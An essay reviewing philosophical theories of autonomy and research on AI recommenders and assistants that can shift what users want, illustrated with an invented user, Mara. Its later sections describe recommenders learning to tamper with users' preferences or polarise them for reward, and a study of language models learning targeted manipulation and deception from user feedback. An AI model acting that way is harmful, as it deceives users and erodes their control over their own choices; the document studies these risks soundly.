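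The assistant buys the coats without asking Mara, and Karlan doubts that a person who merely supervises an automatic system has made a decision at all. The purchases can still go against her values. If she has told the assistant that she wants to spend less on clothes and it keeps buying linen because she never returns any, she fails Watson's test, and Brown would call her misaligned. She would pass both tests if she had looked at the bills and decided that the linen was worth it.

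Her shortlists of jobs and dates meet all four of Karlan's conditions. The decisions are complex, the assistant does part of the work, she can't see how it filters, and she knows little about such filters in general. She probably also has explicit values about these decisions, such as what sort of employer she would work for. Suppose she wants to work for a small firm, but the assistant drops small firms because people with her profile rarely apply to them. She could then choose carefully among five large companies, endorse her choice wholeheartedly, and still have missed what she was looking for. If the assistant explained in one line why it had dropped the small firms, she could put them back.

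Facts about the system can change whether Mara's taste counts as her own, even if her experience stays the same. Suppose the provider pays lower royalties on ambient tracks and has quietly rewarded the assistant for moving listeners towards them. Mara has heard the same songs in the same order and enjoys them as much as before. Frankfurt's judgment of her taste would not change. Dworkin would say that it had failed the test of independence, and Christman's judgment would depend on how she reacted to learning about the reward.

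## Relational theories: dependence, power and answerability

The tests of endorsement and history concern Mara's preferences and how she came by them. Relational theories also take into account the people and companies around her. On the strongest of these theories, two people could have the same preferences, formed in the same way, and only one of them might be autonomous.

Feminist philosophers developed most relational theories of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many of them had distrusted the idea of autonomy because it seemed to glorify a "self-made man" who needs nobody. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited *Relational Autonomy* (2000), supplied a framework that philosophers still use to distinguish procedural, strongly substantive and weakly substantive theories. Unlike procedural theories, strongly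 substantive theories exclude certain preferences, such as wanting to be a slave, from counting as autonomous. Weakly substantive theories exclude no preferences but require certain attitudes towards oneself, such as self-respect.

The distinction between causal and constitutive claims matters more for Mara. The causal claim is that relationships build or stunt the capacities for autonomy. Hardly anyone disputes that children learn to know their own minds from parents, teachers and friends. The constitutive claim is that standing in certain relations is part of being autonomous. Marriage is similarly a relation to another person, so inspecting a woman's thoughts could not show that she is married.

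The causal claim raises an empirical question about AI. Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. She distinguishes handling particular situations from deciding major questions about one's life, such as whether to have children. Mara might stay good at comparing five job openings while getting worse at asking what kind of work she wants, especially if she no longer talks it over with anyone. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, lists the worry that AI support displaces human relationships because it seems safer. Researchers' worry about this isn't evidence of how often it happens.

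### Willing subservience

The standard case for the constitutive claim is the Deferential Wife, whom Thomas Hill described in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud to live this way, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Garnett adds in *Ghost-Written Lives* that the wife may have acquired her values through the same upbringing that gives people all their other values, so her history may not set her apart either.

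Marina Oshana nevertheless denies that she is autonomous, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Oshana argues that autonomy requires actual power over the matters that direct one's life, as well as command over one's own motives. Medieval serfs lacked this power, however contented they were, because the lord of the manor controlled their daily affairs. A newly released prisoner has it, even if he would rather go back to prison.

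By this standard, Mara's music hardly matters because, unlike a job, it doesn't direct her life. But if every employer in her field hired through one platform, and she could neither see nor contest its ranking, Oshana would judge that she lacked autonomy, whether she hated the platform or loved it. As things are, she can search the job boards herself, though that freedom could shrink in practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts that people will depend on assistants more deeply as these systems take on essential tasks in more areas of life, and notes a tension between how much people hand over and how much control they keep.

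Garnett asks what is wrong if the husband has no power over his wife and would accept a refusal. He answers that she treats her husband's wanting something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim does the same with the robber's wishes, but because of the threat. Following an expert is different. Garnett imagines reading an email on his doctor's screen and learning that she recommended medicine X out of spite, although she thinks medicine Y is best for him. If he trusts her expertise, he will now take Y, because he was relying on her judgement rather than her wishes.

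Mara resembles the patient more than the wife. She follows the assistant because she thinks it predicts what will suit her. If she found out that it recommended linen for the profit margin while its own prediction favoured wool, she would buy the wool. But she can't see whether a recommendation is based on the prediction or the margin. If the provider is steering her, it is deceiving her, and she is not subservient in Garnett's sense.

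### Self-trust

Paul Benson and Catriona Mackenzie argue that autonomy depends partly on how a person regards herself. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts him and the science he cites, and comes to think herself incompetent. She can still reason well, but Benson holds that she has lost autonomy because she no longer considers herself fit to answer for what she does. Mackenzie similarly holds that autonomous people must see themselves as entitled to speak for themselves, and thinks they can keep seeing themselves this way only if others recognise that entitlement.

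An assistant that regularly improves on Mara's picks could wear down her confidence in the same way, even without ill will. But some loss of confidence just makes her view of her own abilities more accurate. Carolyn McLeod, who also makes self-trust a condition of autonomy, requires that it be justified, so Mara loses no autonomy by admitting that the assistant is better at judging seams. It would be more serious if her doubt spread from coats to whether she liked the man she had dinner with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real chatbot conversations, treats asking an AI's permission for a decision as delegating a value judgement.

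### Answering in one's own voice

Andrea Westlund's test of autonomy is whether a person holds herself answerable to outside criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place, only one of whom takes up and answers other people's objections. Westlund counts that woman as autonomous, even though the objections don't convince her, but not the other. In her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), Westlund says that deference destroys autonomy when it is so deep that a woman hears every challenge as addressed through her to someone else. A person doesn't have to win the argument to be autonomous, but she does need some humility. If she is too sure of her reasons to consider that they might be wrong, she can also fail the test.

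Suppose a friend asks Mara why she applies only to large companies. If she says "They train people properly", she is answering for herself. She might also be answering for herself if she says "The assistant says they suit me" and can explain why she trusts it about this. If she has to ask the assistant what to reply, and ask again when the friend presses her, she is probably not answering for herself.

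Language models make the test harder to apply because they can supply reasons with every recommendation. Garnett describes people who cite convincing reasons but are really moved by the wishes of someone they defer to, who sometimes gave them those reasons. He suggests watching over time whether their choices follow the reasons or that person's wishes. If Mara learns that large companies in her field have stopped training people but keeps applying to them until the assistant changes its advice, the training wasn't her reason for applying.

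An assistant could also ask Mara the questions. Christman, commenting on Westlund's theory, pointed out that if answering critics matters because it gives people better grounds for their values, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. Westlund thinks answering critics involves more than that, because an autonomous person feels that she owes others an answer. Even on Westlund's view, practicing with a machine might help Mara answer her friend.

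### People who choose to obey

A woman who enters a convent and promises to obey the abbess, after years of thought and without pressure from anyone, seems to be a counterexample to Oshana's theory if she would make the same choice again. Critics find it disrespectful to tell her that she doesn't govern her own life. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* takes the objection further, using the women's mosque movement in Egypt as its example. It presents these women as aiming to perfect their moral capacity, and argues that neither Oshana's nor Westlund's theory explains their agency well because both centre on self-government.

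Oshana can accept that the nun has less autonomy. She grants that autonomy can give way to other values, so saying that someone has less of it is neither an insult nor a reason to interfere. Westlund would count the nun as autonomous so long as she holds herself answerable for her vow. Stoljar replies in *Answerability* that this may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

Garnett's solution seems the most convincing. Like Dworkin, he accepts that someone can autonomously choose a life of obedience, but he holds that she has less autonomy once she is living it. He applies this to the nun and to the Deferential Wife as he imagines her. His view respects the choice without treating obedience as self-direction. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, also finds deference easier to reconcile with autonomy when one considers a life over time.

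Someone might choose to let an AI assistant plan her days, as a nun chooses to live under the rule of her order. But the nun can read the rule and lives under it for several years before taking final vows, whereas an update can change the assistant's behaviour overnight.

Autonomy is supposed to protect people from having others decide for them. Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that if autonomy requires social conditions that are just, oppressed people have less of it, and so less protection, than those who dominate them. The same danger arises with AI. People who can't afford a lawyer or a careers adviser may rely on chatbots the most, and it would be perverse if that reliance gave an official or the chatbot's provider a licence to overrule them. A relational theory can avoid this by treating a bad relation as a reason to restrain whoever holds the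 power, not to interfere with the user's choices.

### A company's advice and a friend's

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, find it unclear whether recommendations are a soft form of power or just word of mouth moved online. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studies how people ask language models for judgements on personal questions that have no correct answer, but it doesn't measure whether they still feel the decision is theirs.

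A good friend knows Mara, can explain why she recommends something, and has a stake in the outcome. An assistant may have far more data about Mara, but friends know other things. Brown gives the example of a mother whose proud and brash son wants to become an oncologist. She asks him how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month. A chatbot could ask the same question if it had learned what he was like.

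Mara can question the assistant as easily as she can question her friend, and as often as she likes. But the assistant's explanation may not match how the jobs were actually ranked, particularly if a separate system chose them and the language model only describes them. The friend can also hide her motives, but Mara can judge what the friend says by their years of other dealings.

The friend and the company differ most in what they stand to lose. If Mara takes a miserable job, the friend will hear about it every Friday, while the company loses nothing unless Mara cancels. The friend's stake doesn't make the advice impartial, since the friend may want her to stay in town. People also rightly take advice from doctors who hardly know them, because doctors have professional duties and patients can sue. Even without a friend's affection, a company's adviser could deserve similar trust if the law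 required it to rank jobs by the user's interests and outsiders could check that it did.

### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree if somebody can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Philosophers call freedom from such power "freedom as non-domination", and Khader reads Oshana as making it a condition of autonomy.

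Suppose that Mara's provider has never rewarded the assistant for moving her towards cheaper tracks. The provider could start tonight by changing a few weights, and she wouldn't notice. Pettit counts manipulation, including the covert shaping of someone's desires, as interference. On his theory, the provider's power to do this is a problem even though it has never used it, because Mara depends on the provider continuing to behave well.

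For Pettit, power over someone's choices is domination only if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of those it affects. Without that condition, shopkeepers would count as dominating us because they can rearrange the shelves, and trusted friends because they could lie. A friend who lies risks the friendship. Mara can punish the company by leaving, but she would lose two years of stored preferences, and a rival might have the same power over her. She would be less dominated if she could take her profile with her, if auditors could inspect the ranking, and if the company had to announce changes to its criteria, even if she went on hearing exactly the same songs.

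That also shows that non-domination can settle little about the taste itself. A power nobody has used makes her position less secure, but it played no part in how she came to like ambient music, so it can hardly make the liking less her own.

### An adviser from outside

For some people the assistant is the least controlling adviser they have. Nadia, an invented example, is nineteen, and her parents choose her courses and friends and expect to choose her husband. Everyone she could ask would give her the same advice. A chatbot can tell her which scholarships exist and how other women of her faith live. Meyers describes education programmes on female genital cutting that she thinks increase autonomy. One invited women to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. A chatbot could do something similar in private, and it could let Nadia rehearse an objection before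 she raises it at home.

Nadia's material position would stay much the same. On Oshana's account, she still needs money, the freedom to travel and a life outside the family that others won't punish her for. Khader warns against telling oppressed people to act as if they were free, because the penalties are real, so a chatbot that simply advised Nadia to leave could put her in danger. Software from outside the family can also reflect the family's assumptions. If the woman in Benson's example had asked a chatbot trained on the medical opinion her husband cited, it might have confirmed his diagnosis.

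An AI adviser could plausibly loosen a family's control over someone. Brown's story of Ellie House shows that recommendations can start someone questioning who she is, but one story doesn't show how often AI advisers loosen that control.

### The relational verdict on Mara

Mackenzie's chapter *Relational autonomy* divides autonomy into separate dimensions, which makes Mara's case easier to judge. Self-determination concerns her opportunities, and she does well on it because she has money, nobody threatens her, and she can cancel the service. Self-governance concerns her skills, some of which she may be losing. Self-authorization means regarding herself as entitled to make her own choices and answer for them. Whether she has it depends on how she responds when friends ask about those choices.

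This has little bearing on whether Mara's taste in music is authentic. Stoljar observed that Westlund's two fundamentalist women are equally being themselves, although only one of them answers her critics, and Westlund came to agree that a person can be authentic without being autonomous. So Mara's love of ambient music could be entirely her own while she has little control over her search for work.

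The relational theories add most to the case of her job shortlists. If the assistant predicted her wishes perfectly, had never manipulated her, and produced shortlists that she endorsed after reading the full log, she would pass the tests of endorsement and history. But she would still depend on a company that could change the filter without telling her, and Oshana and Pettit would both ask what she could do about it if that happened.

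## Formal models of systems that can change what people want

Mara's taste could change without anyone at her provider deciding to change it. A system rewarded for keeping people engaged may earn more from users with some tastes than from users with others, so over enough time it can increase its reward by shifting a user from one taste to another. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who raised it in 2019. Researchers have since modeled it mathematically and tested it on simulated users.

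### When changing the user pays

Suppose Mara's music service trains its recommender by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. The reward is the number of songs Mara finishes. She now finishes six in every session of ten. If she came to love ambient music, she would finish seven, but getting her there would take one session of unfamiliar tracks, and she would finish only two of those.

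Let a be the reward per session from Mara as she is, b the reward per session once her taste has changed, and d the reward from the session that changes it. Over H sessions, leaving her alone earns aH, while changing her earns d + b(H − 1). If b is larger than a, changing her pays when

H > (b − d) / (b − a)

With a = 6, b = 7 and d = 2, the right-hand side is 5, so the change produces a net gain from the sixth session on. Over two years of daily sessions, it adds 725 songs. A system that maximizes songs only in the current session would never make the change, because it loses four songs in that session and the gain of one song per session comes later.

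The program can learn this behaviour by trial and error, without any explicit description of Mara's taste, because its reward is based on the number of songs and includes no penalty for changing her. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest two reasons why b might exceed a. A platform may have more content for some preferences than for others, and strong preferences may produce more engagement than weak ones.

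### Making the person part of the problem

Researchers usually describe such a system as a Markov decision process, with a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps (the horizon). For the music service, the state could be Mara's recent listening, the action could be the next song, and the reward could be 1 if she finishes it.

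The reward function in this set-up never changes, so using it to represent what Mara wants means assuming that her wants never change either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of mental conditions the person might be in. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each condition θ also has its own reward function, which scores events as the person would in that condition.

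Mara can score a song differently today than she would have two years ago, so somebody has to decide which scores the system should maximise. Sometimes one policy is best by the standards of every condition the person could reach. When no policy meets that test, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

The symbol θ represents anything that affects how a person evaluates an event, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want cannot separate these. A "reward change" in these models may therefore be only a new belief about how long linen lasts, rather than a change in preferences.

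### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially dislikes the content, scoring a step of it at −100 and a step of being left alone at +10. One step of the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100 and its absence at −100. If the system then stops showing it, he returns to his original outlook.

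Suppose the system adds up whatever score Bob gives at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and they consider it the closest match to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which count each click as it comes. The totals depend on the horizon:

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content at every step | The same content, scored by his original standards throughout |
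|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Over two steps, the initial −100 and the later +100 cancel out, so leaving Bob alone is still better. Over three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. The formula for Mara gives the same threshold, since (100 + 100) / (100 − 10) is about 2.2.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two sets of standards and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher average score after the change than it could without the change, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change the person's standards.

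Concluding from these numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that the original Bob and the altered Bob score events on the same scale, so that 100 points from one can make up for 100 points from the other. Letting the original Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer would not help, because the altered Bob could raise his scores in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

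Another example has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and scores them at +100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone, even though the two cases are mathematically identical. The models can show that a system has an incentive to change someone, but deciding whether the earlier or the later preferences have authority requires going back to arguments like those of Frankfurt, Mele and Christman.

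### Serving only the preferences a person began with

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy content. But if he is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep supplying that content, and to win him back if he loses interest by himself. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again every few months might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for the same content.

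In Mara's case, this would be an assistant that asked about her taste when she signed up and kept judging its choices by those answers. If she later discovered folk music at a friend's wedding, the assistant would have no reason to play her any, and it might do better by its own measure if she forgot about folk music.

A system that follows someone's initial preferences exactly can also change them and leave them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to pursue it. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. By his initial standards, the assistant should still keep encouraging him indefinitely.

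Another possible remedy is to shorten the horizon. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, and it can't carry out any manipulation that takes several steps. But removing this kind of harmful influence can introduce another, because the system ignores effects that appear later. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns a higher score immediately but later leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A one-step system recommends clickbait every time, whereas a system with a longer horizon would mostly avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

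### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. All of them go wrong somewhere:

| Objective | Standards that score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standards at that moment | Converts Bob whenever the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | The standards the person ends up with | Converts Bob even over a single step, because his earlier objection counts for nothing |
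| Initial reward | The standards the person began with | Locks in a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist, and makes the poet miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the system | Spares Bob but still pushes the poet and serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The standards of the moment, but the person must develop exactly as they would have without the system | Rules out helpful influence too, and in most of the examples permits only inaction |
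| Myopic reward | The standards of the moment, one step ahead | Serves clickbait, and keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is |
| Privileged reward | One set of standards that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's judgement, and can still move the person away from those standards |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every set of standards the person could reach | Often permits nothing except inaction |

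Final reward is the objective most easily mistaken for respect for a person's preferences. It resembles asking Mara after two years whether she is happy with her assistant. An assistant that had shaped her taste to fit its picks would score very well. Manipulated people pass Frankfurt's test of endorsement for much the same reason. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the common practice of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery or leaving out unwelcome information.

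*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports on language models trained with ratings from simulated users. Its results suggest that manipulation can emerge even if only a very small fraction of users reward it with their ratings, and that the model may then target those users. According to the paper, the simulated ratings don't represent real ones in every setting but are plausible for some minorities of users. A company that checked only average satisfaction could easily miss this manipulation.

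The last objective in the table is the most cautious. A policy passes only if every reachable version of the person scores it at least as highly as inaction. The system must then choose a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. Evening out the volume between tracks would probably please every version of Mara, but two years of ambient music would probably fail because the Mara who loved guitar bands would object. It is also unclear what inaction means for a music player, since it might be silence, last year's playlists or a random song.

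In this formalism, a person's standards can score events but can't directly score the change from one set of standards to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters a great deal for autonomy. Mara may not mind ending up with a new taste but may mind her taste changing without her knowledge, and the model can't directly represent that objection.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to fill this gap. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. They track beliefs separately and distinguish the algorithm's actions from the interface's design, which people control. The system tries to raise the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change them. One limit caps the conflict between layers, such as when an assistant encourages Mara's wish for new coats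 despite her commitment to thrift. Another requires that, looking back, she would not prefer a readily available alternative to the course her life took.

This fits the philosophical tests better than a single score does. But the second limit uses the person's final preferences to evaluate the whole course, and final reward was so easy to exploit because it did the same. Kanwal and Tran therefore have to rely mostly on their separate limit on manipulation to prevent such exploitation, and someone would still have to decide how much of each kind of change to tolerate. They offer a mathematical sketch and no experiment.

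They also criticise the cautious objective for tending to recommend inaction, because inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable. This criticism is slightly unfair. Inaction always passes the first part of the test, but the second part rejects it whenever another policy is better by one set of standards and no worse by the rest. The real difficulty is that such policies may be rare when a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

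### Simulated users and "safe shifts"

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that, before releasing a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change users' preferences and penalise it during training for changes that look suspicious.

To test this, they built simulated users whose true preferences they could inspect. Each user's taste is a direction, measured in degrees, and items closer to that direction engage the user more. At each step the user picks an item from a selection, usually an engaging one. The user's taste then shifts towards whatever they expect the system to supply, balanced against enjoyment under their current taste. This is close to Elster's sour grapes, except that users in the model weigh up the change, while Elster's fox doesn't notice it.

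All the users' tastes started near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting tastes there. They then trained a neural network to infer changing tastes from the selections users were shown and the choices they made, since a real company would see only those.

They picked two "safe shifts" that they somewhat trusted and measured how far each recommender departed from them, rather than trying to define a bad change. One was no change from the user's initial taste. The other was the change that would occur if the user saw random selections, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Ideally, they would have compared each user with someone who had access to all the content and could take it all in, but no such person exists to supply data.

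The table gives average totals for four recommenders with access to the users' true dynamics. The first column of numbers shows the chosen items' scores under users' tastes at the time, and the next two show the same items' scores under the safe alternatives.

| Recommender | Taste at the time (engagement) | Initial taste | Taste under random selections | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
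| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender earned 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items users chose were worth almost nothing when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty reversed this. The sum of the three measures proves little by itself, since the penalised systems were trained on exactly those measures with equal weights. The loss of engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, but it amounts to 30 per cent, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

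The method also worked less well when the measures relied on the neural network's estimates. It still ranked the penalised long-run system above the unpenalised one, but it scored the unpenalised system's choices at 1.28 by the initial taste, when the true figure was −0.08, and at 2.05 by the random taste, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on these estimates would have identified the worse system but underestimated how bad it was.

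Random selections are a doubtful baseline for Mara. Without her assistant, she would ask friends, listen to the radio and go back to bands she knew. A random feed usefully removes the recommender's steering, but it would also change her taste, in a direction that depended on what the catalogue contained. It therefore doesn't show what taste she would have developed without the assistant.

### User tampering

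Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. A recommender can therefore change users' preferences without meeting the definition, as long as it would have learned to make the same recommendations without that effect.

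Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained the recommender on five kinds of user. One with strong left-wing views, for example, begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Under the simulation's one rule about influence, which they base on research into social media, articles from the opposing side make a user more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

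The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter, it inferred which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. Fifteen left-wing articles would bring six clicks at the original rate and about eleven at the upper limit. Right-wing users got the same treatment with the sides reversed. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, mostly got what they already liked. The recommender followed the same phases with users who were not in its training.

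A much cruder recommender, which chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, collected similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the manipulative strategy even though an alternative was available. The result might also suggest that a company could give up tampering without losing much reward. But the random phase would have shown left-wing users some right-wing articles, so part of the crude system's success may have come from polarising people by accident.

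The recommender could profit from polarising people only because the simulation included a rule by which people became polarised. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues placed the predictable users where a long-run recommender would have a reason to push people. These are fair ways to show that ordinary training can find and exploit such an opportunity, but they provide no evidence that any deployed recommender does so. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstract, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for changing users' politics, but did not claim that this was already happening.

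### Narrowing without a plan

A recommender can narrow someone's taste without ever accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later. Suppose Mara's music service starts with slightly higher scores for ambient tracks than for guitar bands. It plays more ambient, she finishes some of it, and the next round of training treats those plays as evidence that she likes it. Guitar tracks get few chances to improve their scores. If music also becomes more pleasant with repetition, her taste will shift toward what the service plays. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction as the long-run one, though less strongly.

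*SimUSER* (2025) reports a similar drift among 50 film viewers simulated by language models. The viewers were shown only action and horror films and came to rate those genres higher, mainly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. They tended to rate most other genres lower. But the models' training data may include the finding that people come to like what they see often, and the simulation could be reproducing that finding. The result shows that such a simulation can produce the effect, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in people.

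Feedback loops may also have opposite effects on a person and a population. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used about a million real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people to simulate what they would buy next. At each purchase, a simulated shopper either followed the recommender or chose independently from a mixture of popular, familiar and unknown products. The recommender periodically retrained on the results. Individual shoppers bought a wider range of products, but demand across all shoppers became more concentrated on a few popular ones. With some algorithms, shoppers also became more alike. The wider range of individual purchases contrasts with earlier simulations, which had found that such loops narrow what people see.

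If everybody's new purchases come from the same short list, Mara's wardrobe could become more varied than it used to be and also more like everyone else's. A service could then truthfully tell her that it had broadened her taste. But the simulation tracks purchases, and its shoppers' only wants are a formula based largely on their past buying and on what is popular, so it can't show whether anyone came to prefer the popular products.

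With chatbots, a feedback loop can run through many people at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who all consult the same language model, which learns their beliefs and repeats a blend of them back. Users treat its answers as independent evidence, although the answers partly consist of their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become more confident. The language model then learns from their increased confidence.

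Let N be the number of users plus the one language model, λ₁ the weight the language model gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the language model's. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs settle on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and that they almost surely never do if it is greater than 1. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. The threshold is less alarming than it looks, because people may trust a source less when it merely averages a large crowd, and the formal model leaves out fact-checking and conversation between users. Qiu and colleagues also looked for this feedback loop in real chatbot use, with mixed findings. The proof concerns beliefs about a quantity with a true value, which taste in music lacks, but a group could still become increasingly confident in preferences that the language model had picked up from the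 group and repeated back to it.

### Users who push back

Most of these models treat the user as passive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can click less on recommendations when they notice their opinions drifting. In one set of simulations, users who kept clicking at a fixed rate ended up with opinions much like the recommended ones, while those who steadily clicked less kept their original opinions. A third group, who adjusted their clicking to how far they had drifted, ended up closer to their original opinions than to the recommendations. In a further simulation, this third strategy served the user best of the three.

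*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the approach to social networks. It cites surveys in which people say they consider how their viewing choices will affect future recommendations, and psychological research suggesting that opinions return to a baseline after temporary changes. Both papers give a reason to doubt that real people would drift as much as passive models predict. But users can resist drift in this way only if they have a stable original opinion and can tell that they are leaving it. Mara never noticed that she was drifting, and if her taste in music was still forming when she signed up, she may have had no baseline to return to.

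A user's behaviour can also change lastingly because the platform corrects its estimate of what the user likes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a platform that underestimates how much a user likes some kind of content. The model penalises changes to recommendations, so the platform ignores small signs of its error. Temporarily showing the user more of this content can produce a signal strong enough to make the platform update, and the user goes on consuming more of it after the intervention ends. If the service played Mara folk music for a month and learned that she had always liked it, her listening would change for good while her taste stayed the same. Her listening record alone would not show whether she had always liked folk music or had learned to like it that month.

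## Experiments on what people watch, hear and buy

An experiment can come closer than a listening record to showing whether someone's taste has changed. If researchers randomly assign recommendations, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the recommendations. It is harder to tell what the recommendations changed. Someone who plays a recommended song may have noticed it for the first time, learned something about it, rated it higher than she otherwise would have, or come to like it more. Researchers have measured the first three effects fairly well but have seldom measured the last directly.

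### Moving people's ratings

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by a University of Minnesota laboratory, to re-rate films. When the site showed no prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When it showed a "prediction" one point above or below the earlier rating, the new ratings moved towards it. Users sensed that something was wrong, and Cosley and colleagues concluded that people can detect a system that manipulates its predictions.

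Those users were remembering films, and a vague memory is easy to influence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore had people rate things they had just seen (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013). In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them also read that a recommender predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five, but the researchers had assigned that number at random. The table gives the average ratings. People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

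| When the prediction appeared | Predicted 1.5 stars | Predicted 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The gap in the first row is 0.71 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-to-large effect. The gap in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

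The second experiment used a real recommender, and the researchers raised or lowered some of its predictions by 1.5 stars. Relative to the system's actual predictions, people who saw a raised prediction rated their programme about half a star higher than people who saw a lowered one. In the third, 61 people rated jokes shown next to predictions that were off by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. On average, each star of distortion moved a rating by 0.35 stars, but the effect varied a great deal between individuals, and a few people's ratings moved slightly away from the prediction.

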